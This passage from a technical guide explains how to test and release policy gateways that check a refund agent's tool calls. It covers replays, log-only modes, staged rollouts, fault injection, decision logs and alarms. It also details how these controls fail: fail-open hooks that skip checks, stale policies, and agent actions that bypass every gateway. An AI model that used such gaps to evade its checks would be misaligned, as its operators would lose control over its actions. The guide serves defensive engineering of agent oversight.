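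Validation can't determine whether 100 dollars is the right limit, but replaying recorded calls shows how the new limit would affect real work. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that does this for permissions on cloud resources. The tool evaluates access attempts from the last 90 days under both the current and proposed policies and reports the differences. Using the same attempts for both policies separates the effect of the policy change from anything else that has changed since they were recorded.

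The shop should predict the differences before it runs the replay. Suppose the current policy allowed 10,000 recorded refunds, and 1,200 of them were for more than 100 dollars. The new 100-dollar limit should refuse exactly those 1,200, while a limit mistyped as 1,000 dollars would refuse none of them.

The size of the sample matters too. The command in Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access* uses only the most recent 1,000 log entries. The shop makes 90 calls a second when it is busy, so 1,000 calls would cover 11 seconds and include about 25 refunds. If one call in 10,000 issues a gift card, the chance that the sample contains none is

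0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90%.

A sample of about 30,000 calls would have a 95% chance of including at least one such call. The shop receives that many in less than six minutes, but it should choose calls from different days and hours and add rare ones by hand.

A replay should use the same software as the gateways. Google's gradual release in May tested the new code without a policy that used it. Loading the June policy into a test copy of Service Control and sending it a few requests would probably have exposed the crash. However, a replay can't show how the agent would react to a refusal, because the recorded calls were made under the old rules.

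### Log-only and dry-run modes

The next step is to run the policy on live calls in log-only mode. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that AgentCore can do this for a single policy while the active policies decide the result. AgentCore counts how often each log-only policy matches and how often it would have changed the decision.

How the shop writes its new limit determines whether the second count is useful. Suppose an active rule permits refunds of up to 500 dollars, and the agent requests 300.

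| New rule in log-only mode | Effect if the rule became active | Counted as a changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid refunds above 100 dollars | The refund is refused | Yes |
| Permit refunds up to 100 dollars | The old rule still permits the refund | No |

The test would never show the permission changing a decision, however long it ran. The shop might then activate the permission and delete the old rule, and refunds above 100 dollars would stop without any warning from the test. AWS describes a sustained count of zero as a sign that activating a policy won't block current traffic. That is correct here, because the refunds stop when the shop deletes the old rule, not when it activates the permission.

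A count of zero for the prohibition would probably mean that the rule names the wrong tool or can't read the amount, since the replay predicted that it would refuse 12% of refunds.

AgentCore also tests each log-only policy separately from the others. Suppose the shop adds two log-only policies, one that permits gift cards and one that prohibits gift cards above 50 dollars. The prohibition changes no decisions, because no active rule allows gift cards yet, and the permission appears to allow cards of any value. The shop needs a replay to see what the two rules would do together.

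Log-only mode for the whole policy engine overrides the setting on each policy. An administrator who turned it on to test the 100-dollar limit would also stop the gateway from enforcing the old 500-dollar limit. AWS's sample command for creating a log-only policy ignores validation findings, so anyone who copies it should validate the policy before activating it.

Google's tutorial starts its gateway in dry-run mode, registers the services the agent needs, adds permissions, and then switches to enforcement. The sample dry-run log marks requests to three Google services as "ALLOWED", although the agent doesn't get permission to use them until a later step. "ALLOWED" therefore seems to mean that the gateway let the request through during the dry run, not that it would do so under enforcement. The log still shows which services need a permission.

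Switching to enforcement also changes the "failOpen" setting. In dry run, the tutorial sets it to true, so a check that takes longer than a second doesn't interrupt the agent. The enforced configuration sets it to false, so slow checks block calls. If 0.1% of checks are slow, 3.9% of the shop's tasks would have at least one call blocked for a reason unrelated to the new rules. The shop could count slow checks during the dry run, or enforce the rules first and change "failOpen" a day later, though the gateway would still be stricter during that day than in dry run.

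### Releasing to a few gateways, then widening

A policy that passes these tests can still fail on live gateways, so the shop should release it in stages. If it runs ten copies of its gateway, it could put the new policy on one copy, then two, four, six, eight and ten. In AgentCore, an administrator chooses which gateways use a policy engine, so an operator with several gateways could first attach an engine with the new rules to just one.

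Each stage has to last long enough to show a problem. A refund task takes almost seven minutes, so ten minutes is enough for a task to start and finish under the new rules. In that time, one copy handles about 135 refunds. If a fault wrongly blocks one refund in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.99^135 ≈ 74%.

A fault that affects one refund in 1,000 has only a 13% chance of appearing in the first stage. That stage is good for catching crashes and large mistakes, but rare faults may not appear until the policy is running on every copy.

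Alarms also take time to go off. Google Cloud (2026) describes an incident on 27 February 2026 in which a configuration change to a safety filter for all Gemini models caused errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The automatic alert came 17 minutes after the errors began. With stages ten minutes apart, a fault that went undetected for that long would have reached two of the shop's ten copies.

The shop also has to decide which signals should stop the release. The new limit is supposed to refuse more refunds, so a rise in refusals isn't enough. Based on the replay, the first copy should refuse about 16 of the 135 refunds it handles in ten minutes. If it refuses 40, or refuses any order lookups, the shop should stop the release and return the copy to the old policy.

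Cloudflare has built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the health of the network, and automatically reverses a change if something goes wrong. When Cloudflare changes its Workers service, it also releases the change to non-paying customers first. The shop could similarly start by applying a policy change to test orders from its own staff.

A staged release with six stages that start ten minutes apart leaves the gateways on mixed versions for at least 50 minutes. During that time, the shop should send all of a task's calls to the same copy to limit the harm from retries.

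### Keeping a tested way back

Before the outage, Google had built a switch to turn off the faulty part of Service Control, but getting the switch to every region still took 40 minutes. The shop should know how long its own rollback takes, and it can measure this during the first stage by releasing the new policy to one copy, returning that copy to the old rules, and releasing the new policy again. This also checks that the current gateway software can still load the old policy.

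In AgentCore, an operator can move an active policy back to log-only mode within a few seconds, without deleting it. If the policy is a prohibition, the agent can again do whatever it blocked, but if it is the only policy that permits refunds, all refunds stop. The shop should write down the exact rollback step for each release beforehand, instead of relying on "turn off the new rule".

Returning to the old rules doesn't undo what happened under the new ones, so the shop still has to find any refunds that the faulty policy wrongly allowed.

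### A separate route for urgent restrictions

A delay of 50 minutes is fine for a new convenience, such as letting the agent send customers a free return label. It is far too long for withdrawing a stolen credential. At the agent's normal pace, a thief could make 60 refund requests in each ten-minute stage. If the withdrawal went through the stages above, the share of copies that still accepted the credential would fall from 90% to 20%, and the number of requests that got through would be

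60 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 174.

At $100 each, that would cost $17,400, and a thief could work much faster than the agent. With the shop's fast list of withdrawn agents, which each copy fetches every five seconds, about $25 would get through on average.

On the fast route, a mistake reaches every gateway almost at once. Suppose a bad entry blocks all refunds for 25 minutes. At 135 refunds a minute and $5 per delayed refund, that would cost about $17,000. If one entry in 100 had such a mistake, the average cost would be about $170 per entry. That is worth paying to stop a thief, but not to get return labels out 50 minutes sooner. All these figures are illustrative.

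Cloudflare had an outage of this kind on 5 December 2025, while its engineers were protecting customers against a serious flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. They released the protection gradually, but an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the change, so they turned the testing tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

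Cloudflare disabled a rule with a kill switch that it had used many times, but never on a rule of this type. This triggered a bug that had been in an older version of Cloudflare's software for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

Turning off the test tool wasn't urgent, and it could have gone through the gradual system. The fast route should accept only restrictions that can't wait, and it should keep these checks:

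- **Format:** the control plane accepts only complete identifiers of agents or credentials, with no blank fields or wildcards.

- **Size:** an entry that would block more than a small share of current traffic needs a second person's approval.
- **Trial:** one gateway copy applies the entry first and shows that it refuses the stolen credential and still allows a normal call.

The trial might take ten seconds, during which the thief could make one more request at the agent's usual pace. That risk is worth taking to protect against a crash on all ten copies. If a copy can't read an entry, it should keep its previous list and raise an alarm.

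Sometimes the shop urgently needs to loosen a rule, for example because a faulty policy is blocking every refund. Publishing a newly written permission through the fast route would be dangerous, so it is safer to use that route only to restore a policy that was recently in force on all ten copies. The list of withdrawn credentials has to stay separate from those policies, or restoring yesterday's policy would make the stolen credential valid again.

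## Testing enforcement under failure

Ordinary tests check a gateway's answers only while everything works. The shop might confirm that its gateway allows an 80-dollar refund and refuses one for 450 dollars. Both tests would pass even if the gateway let every refund through whenever the decision service was down. Agent tests often have the same gap. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) points out that most of them assume every tool works.

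Fault injection means deliberately breaking one part of a test system and recording what happens to the next calls. Microsoft's *Chaos Testing Your AI Agents with Agent SRE* suggests starting with tool errors, missing or conflicting policies, exceeded resource limits and unavailable services. The shop can find more faults to inject in its table of how each component handles errors.

### What to compare

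Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested Oathpost, a product that can check an agent's calls in four places, including a gateway and a coding agent's hook, all using the same decision service. The product's own 186 test cases showed no difference between the four, so Shaw generated 1,360 more with awkward values. Five of these exposed a fault in the hook. If an argument contained a whole number of 2^53 or more, the hook never queried the decision service. The hook fails open by default, so it didn't stop the call, even when a rule limited the argument to 100.

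Comparing decisions can miss such faults. Shaw also removed the arguments from requests on their way to the decision service. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, and only comparing the recorded request with the original exposed the fault. The shop's refund test could also pass for the wrong reason. If the gateway lost the amount, an "allow only up to 100" rule would still refuse the 450-dollar refund.

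The tester also needs evidence from outside the gateway. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, judged each trial by a record kept in the system the agent was trying to change. In 100 trials with invalid or outdated authorization, a fail-open configuration carried out all 100 actions and a fail-closed one carried out none. But in 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the same fail-closed configuration performed 117 actions more than once. A fuller version, which gave each action a stable identifier, repeated none. Failing closed doesn't prevent double refunds, so the shop has to test for them separately.

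### A test plan for the refund agent

The shop can run its tests against a fake refund system that records every payment. Each run starts with a request for a 450-dollar refund while everything works, to confirm that the gateway refuses it. The tester then injects the fault and sends an order lookup, a 90-dollar refund request and another 450-dollar refund request. The system must never pay the 450-dollar refund. The other two requests show whether the gateway blocks too much or too little.

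The expected results follow from the shop's failure settings and its maximum policy age, which is three minutes for refunds and an hour for lookups.

| Fault | Order lookup | 90-dollar refund | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision takes 1.1 seconds, timeout is one second | Allowed after one second | Held, even if a late "allow" arrives | Times of the timeout and the verdict, payments |
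| Decision service unreachable | Allowed | Held | Type of error, number of retries, payments |
| Reply unreadable | Allowed | Held | Raw reply, how the gateway classified it |
| Policy last confirmed four minutes ago | Allowed | Held | Policy age in each record |
| Control plane offers version 41 after version 42 | Allowed under version 42 | Allowed under version 42 | Report of the rejected snapshot, version in each record |
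| Cold start while the control plane is down | Refused if it reaches this copy | Refused if it reaches this copy | Readiness signal, the load balancer's traffic log |
| Control plane down for 70 minutes | Allowed for about an hour, then refused | Allowed for about three minutes, then held | Time of the last allowed call of each kind |
| All copies reconnect after ten minutes | Allowed throughout | Held until the copy confirms its policy | Load on the control plane, time until the last copy recovers |

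An injected fault has to be able to change the result. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) applies this to misrouted calls by sending them only to tools that behave differently from the intended one. In the row with the older snapshot, the fault can change the result because version 41 would allow the 450-dollar refund and version 42 refuses it.

AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* contains a similar table for a real product. If the queue for security records is full, AegisAgent refuses risky actions and any that change data, but still evaluates low-risk reads. If the gateway is unreachable, its client library refuses all actions, including reads. The guide states that a test backs every row, but it doesn't name a test for a full queue or for a policy file that the gateway can't parse.

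#### Slow, frozen and recovering services

A service can be "unreachable" because of different faults, and their effects can differ. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, injected 13 kinds of fault into Oathpost's decision service and the systems it depends on. When the database stopped, requests failed within about two seconds. When the database froze, connections stayed open and its own time limits didn't work, because it was no longer running to enforce them. The decision service stayed responsive because it was capped at 64 simultaneous requests and refused the rest.

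Slowness can do almost as much damage as an outage. Shaw added 50 ms of delay in each direction between the decision service and its database. Only about 12% of the requests sent during the fault got a decision, because each request needs several trips to the database while other requests wait for the same lock. In its tests, the shop should therefore slow down the systems behind the decision service as well as the service itself.

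The tester also has to keep monitoring after the fault is repaired. Across all of Shaw's runs, 4,548 decisions, or 3.6%, arrived after the two-second limit at which Oathpost's client library stops waiting. Many came from requests that had queued during the fault and completed once it ended. A gateway that acted on a late decision could pay a refund after telling the agent that the check had failed.

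Ten gateway copies reconnecting at once put little load on a control plane, so the shop should simulate as many as it expects to run. It should also test releasing held refunds, since a three-hour outage could leave about 24,300 of them. If the decision service handles 100 checks a second and normal traffic uses 90, clearing the backlog takes at least 40 minutes and leaves no spare capacity during that time. Releasing three refunds a second is safer but takes two and a quarter hours.

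Repeating the 70-minute outage 300 times in sequence would take two weeks. The shop can instead shorten the age limits to a few seconds in the test system, then do a few full-length runs to catch problems that take real time to appear, such as expired credentials.

### What a clean result establishes

Suppose the shop injects 300 independent failures, sends a forbidden refund during each, and the gateway never allows one. If the true rate of wrongly allowed refunds were 1%, the chance of a clean result would be

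0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. This is the same 3/n limit as for the gift-card tool, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The shop should also fix the fault and then restart the count from zero.

Wrongly allowing even 1% of the refunds that a policy would refuse can matter. If 24,300 refunds are requested during a three-hour outage and the policy would refuse 2% of them (486), a gateway with that error rate would pay about five refunds it should have refused.

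The result applies only to the faults tested, in the proportions tested. If the shop divides 300 tests evenly among seven faults, each gets about 43, and the limit for any one fault is about 7%. An untested eighth fault could let every refund through.

It is easier to collect many test results than independent ones. In Shaw's 70 runs, clients received 125,112 decisions, and every one had a matching record. Treating the decisions as independent would put the rate of missing records below 0.0024%. Shaw rejects that calculation because the risk is concentrated in the fraction of a second when a fault begins or ends. Fault events are a better unit to count, and most faults were tested in only five runs. Five clean runs show only that fewer than about 45% of such runs would go wrong. Repeating one script 300 times mostly repeats the same test, so the shop should vary the timing, load, gateway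 copy and arguments.

Some injected faults also never take effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents that use tools, the fault occurred in 71% to 99% of trials, depending on the fault. The study excluded the rest, leaving 1,694 of 1,920 trials. If only 71% of the shop's 300 faults occurred, it would have 213 valid tests and a limit of 1.4%. The injection tool should therefore log when each fault starts and which call it affects.

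A test must also include calls that the policy refuses, or it can't show that refusals hold during a fault. Shaw's main fault runs included no call that an enforced rule would have refused. They are good evidence that Oathpost keeps its records during a fault, but they don't test whether it would have stopped a forbidden refund.

Testers also need to know that their checks can detect a failure. Shaw repeated the database crash with a setting that confirms each write before it reaches the disk. The crashes then erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs, and the test detected all seven. The shop could check its own tests by setting a test gateway to fail open and confirming that they report the 450-dollar payment.

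### What to put in each decision record

Investigators need to know which policy the gateway applied and whether it completed the check. For a refund refused under the new limit, the record could look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | 42 | Identifies calls decided under old rules |
| Policy age | Confirmed 40 seconds earlier | Shows whether the policy was fresh enough for a refund |
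| Verdict | Deny | Gives the answer that the policy produced |
| Reason | Amount above 100 dollars | Separates a refusal from a failed check |
| Delay | 12 ms | Reveals a check that is becoming slow |
| Fallback | None | Shows whether a failure setting decided the result |
| Result | Not forwarded | Shows what the gateway did with the call |

The verdict and the result need separate fields because they can differ in log-only mode, and a check that times out has no verdict. The record also needs the tool, its arguments, the gateway copy, and an identifier that appears in the refund system's log.

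According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, OPA records the policy revision, the input, the result and the time. The log has no standard field for the policy's age or for a fallback, so the gateway has to add them. The gateway must also write its own record when OPA is unreachable, since OPA can't log a request it never received. If the operator has set a rate limit, OPA discards records above it, so a call may have taken place even if the log has no record of it.

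Oathpost writes each record to disk before it answers, so that the record survives a crash. On Shaw's laptop, this took up about 45% of the decision service's time at low load. One customer's agents could make about 58 decisions a second before more than 1% of them took over half a second. The shop makes 90 calls a second, but only two or three are refunds. It could wait for the disk on refunds and emails, and write the records of lookups in the background.

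### Alarms

A single count of refusals combines requests that the policy forbids with requests refused because the decision service is down. If the agent requests many forbidden refunds, the policy is working and someone should investigate the agent. During an outage, someone should repair the service, since the agent may be behaving normally.

Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, can query outside services before it accepts a change. It counts rejections by cause, which separates real refusals from failed checks. In the example in Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, 13 of 15 rejections are real refusals, one comes from a service that always times out, and one comes from a service that returns an invalid response. But if the operator has chosen to fail open, failed checks don't appear in the count, because Kubernetes doesn't reject the change.

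Envoy, an open-source proxy, also counts those cases, with separate counters for refusals, errors, requests allowed despite an error, and requests allowed because someone had turned the check off (*External Authorization*). The last two should stay at zero for refunds above 20 dollars, and the shop should alert someone immediately if either rises.

A small number of failed checks is normal. The shop runs 5,400 checks a minute, so if the timeout meets its target of at most one late check in 4,000, one or two checks will be late each minute. An alarm set at 20 failed checks a minute would rarely go off by chance.

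Envoy leaves its duration field empty if a check doesn't complete, so averaging the recorded durations can understate the delay. If 90 of 100 checks take 20 ms and the other ten time out after one second, the recorded durations average 20 ms, but the agent waited 118 ms on average. The shop should therefore record each timeout as a one-second wait and mark it as incomplete.

Two more alarms give early warning. One goes off when a copy's policy is two minutes old, a minute before refunds stop. The other goes off when a copy has written no records for ten seconds, since each copy normally handles about nine calls a second. The shop can test all its alarms by checking that each injected fault triggers the right one.

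### Reviewing an incident

After an incident, the shop can measure the harm by replaying the logged calls against the policy that should have applied. The method is the same as replaying calls before a release.

Suppose the shop publishes version 42, with the 100-dollar limit, at 14:00. A faulty cache keeps offering version 41 to the seventh gateway copy and confirming it as current, so the age limit never stops refunds there. Engineers fix the cache at 14:40. In those 40 minutes the copy receives 540 refund requests. For four of the minutes its decision service is also down, and because its emergency budget is already spent, it holds all 54 requests that arrive. The replay under version 42 gives these illustrative results:

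| What the seventh copy did | Refunds | Version 42 allows | Version 42 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed under version 41 | 476 | 419 | 57 |
| Refused under version 41 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Held because the check failed | 54 | 47 | 7 |
| Total | 540 | 466 | 74 |

The copy wrongly allowed 57 of the 74 refunds it should have refused (77%) and wrongly blocked 47 of the 466 it should have allowed (10%). The 77% error rate shows that the new limit had hardly any effect on this copy. Measuring both errors as shares of all 540 refunds would obscure this, because the rates would be 11% and 9%.

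About two of the 57 payments fall in the first minute, when even a healthy copy might not have polled yet. The shop should report those separately, because fixing the cache wouldn't have prevented them. Staff also need to review all 57, because a customer may have deserved a refund that exceeded the limit.

The replay needs the data that the rules used at the time. A customer who is now in the loyalty scheme may not have been in it at 14:10. OPA can save the results of outside lookups for this purpose, but it leaves them out when a record gets too large. Operators can also hide sensitive fields, and if they hide the refund amount, nobody can replay the check against the refund limit.

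Finally, an "allow" in the log doesn't prove that a payment went out. In Shaw's runs, the decision service recorded decisions for 287 requests that got no answer. The shop should match each record with the refund system's payments before counting a refund as wrongly paid. Otherwise, it could count one refund that the agent requested three times as three losses.

### Actions that never reach the gateway

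Fault injection tests how a gateway handles the calls it receives. Neither fault injection nor the gateway's own records can show how many of the agent's actions never pass through the gateway.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured this by comparing two records of the same run. One lists the decisions of the control, such as a gateway. The other comes from a sensor in the core of the operating system, which records what the agent's programs actually did. guardscope sorts each action into one of three groups:

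- **Checked:** the control made a decision about the action.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without a decision.
- **Prevented:** something other than the policy, such as a network filter, blocked the action.

Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions in eight arrangements, from no control to a control inside the operating system. They replayed the actions from a script, without a language model, so every run was identical. Before each run, guardscope sent an action that the policy had to refuse, and it started measuring only after the refusal appeared in the control's records. Otherwise, actions sent while a gateway was still starting up would have looked like bypasses.

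A gateway alone checked only the kind of tool call it was set up to carry. Adding a network filter prevented two other actions. A gateway combined with the agent program's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy check. The control inside the operating system checked seven actions, refusing one of them, and missed eight, including all seven tool calls.

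guardscope's full coverage table is much larger than these measurements. It covers 15 kinds of action in eight arrangements, which makes 120 results. The test actions belonged to only four of the 15 kinds, so measurements can support at most 32 results, and the other 88 come from analysing the designs. One of the main conclusions is that five kinds of action escape every arrangement except a control inside the operating system. The runs tested only one of those five.

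The measurements also show that the derived results can be too optimistic. The table marks tool calls as checkable by a control inside the operating system, yet the tested product missed all of them. Toyoda and colleagues explain that the table shows the most such a control could cover, while actual coverage depends on which events the product monitors. Also, "checked" means only that the control made a decision, which could be wrong.

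For refunds, the refund system's log is a better source than the operating system because it includes the amount and the order number. Every payment in the log should match an "allow" record from the gateway with the same identifier. If a payment has no match, either it bypassed the gateway or the gateway's record of it was lost, and the shop should investigate both possibilities. The shop can check lookups the same way, using the order database's access log.
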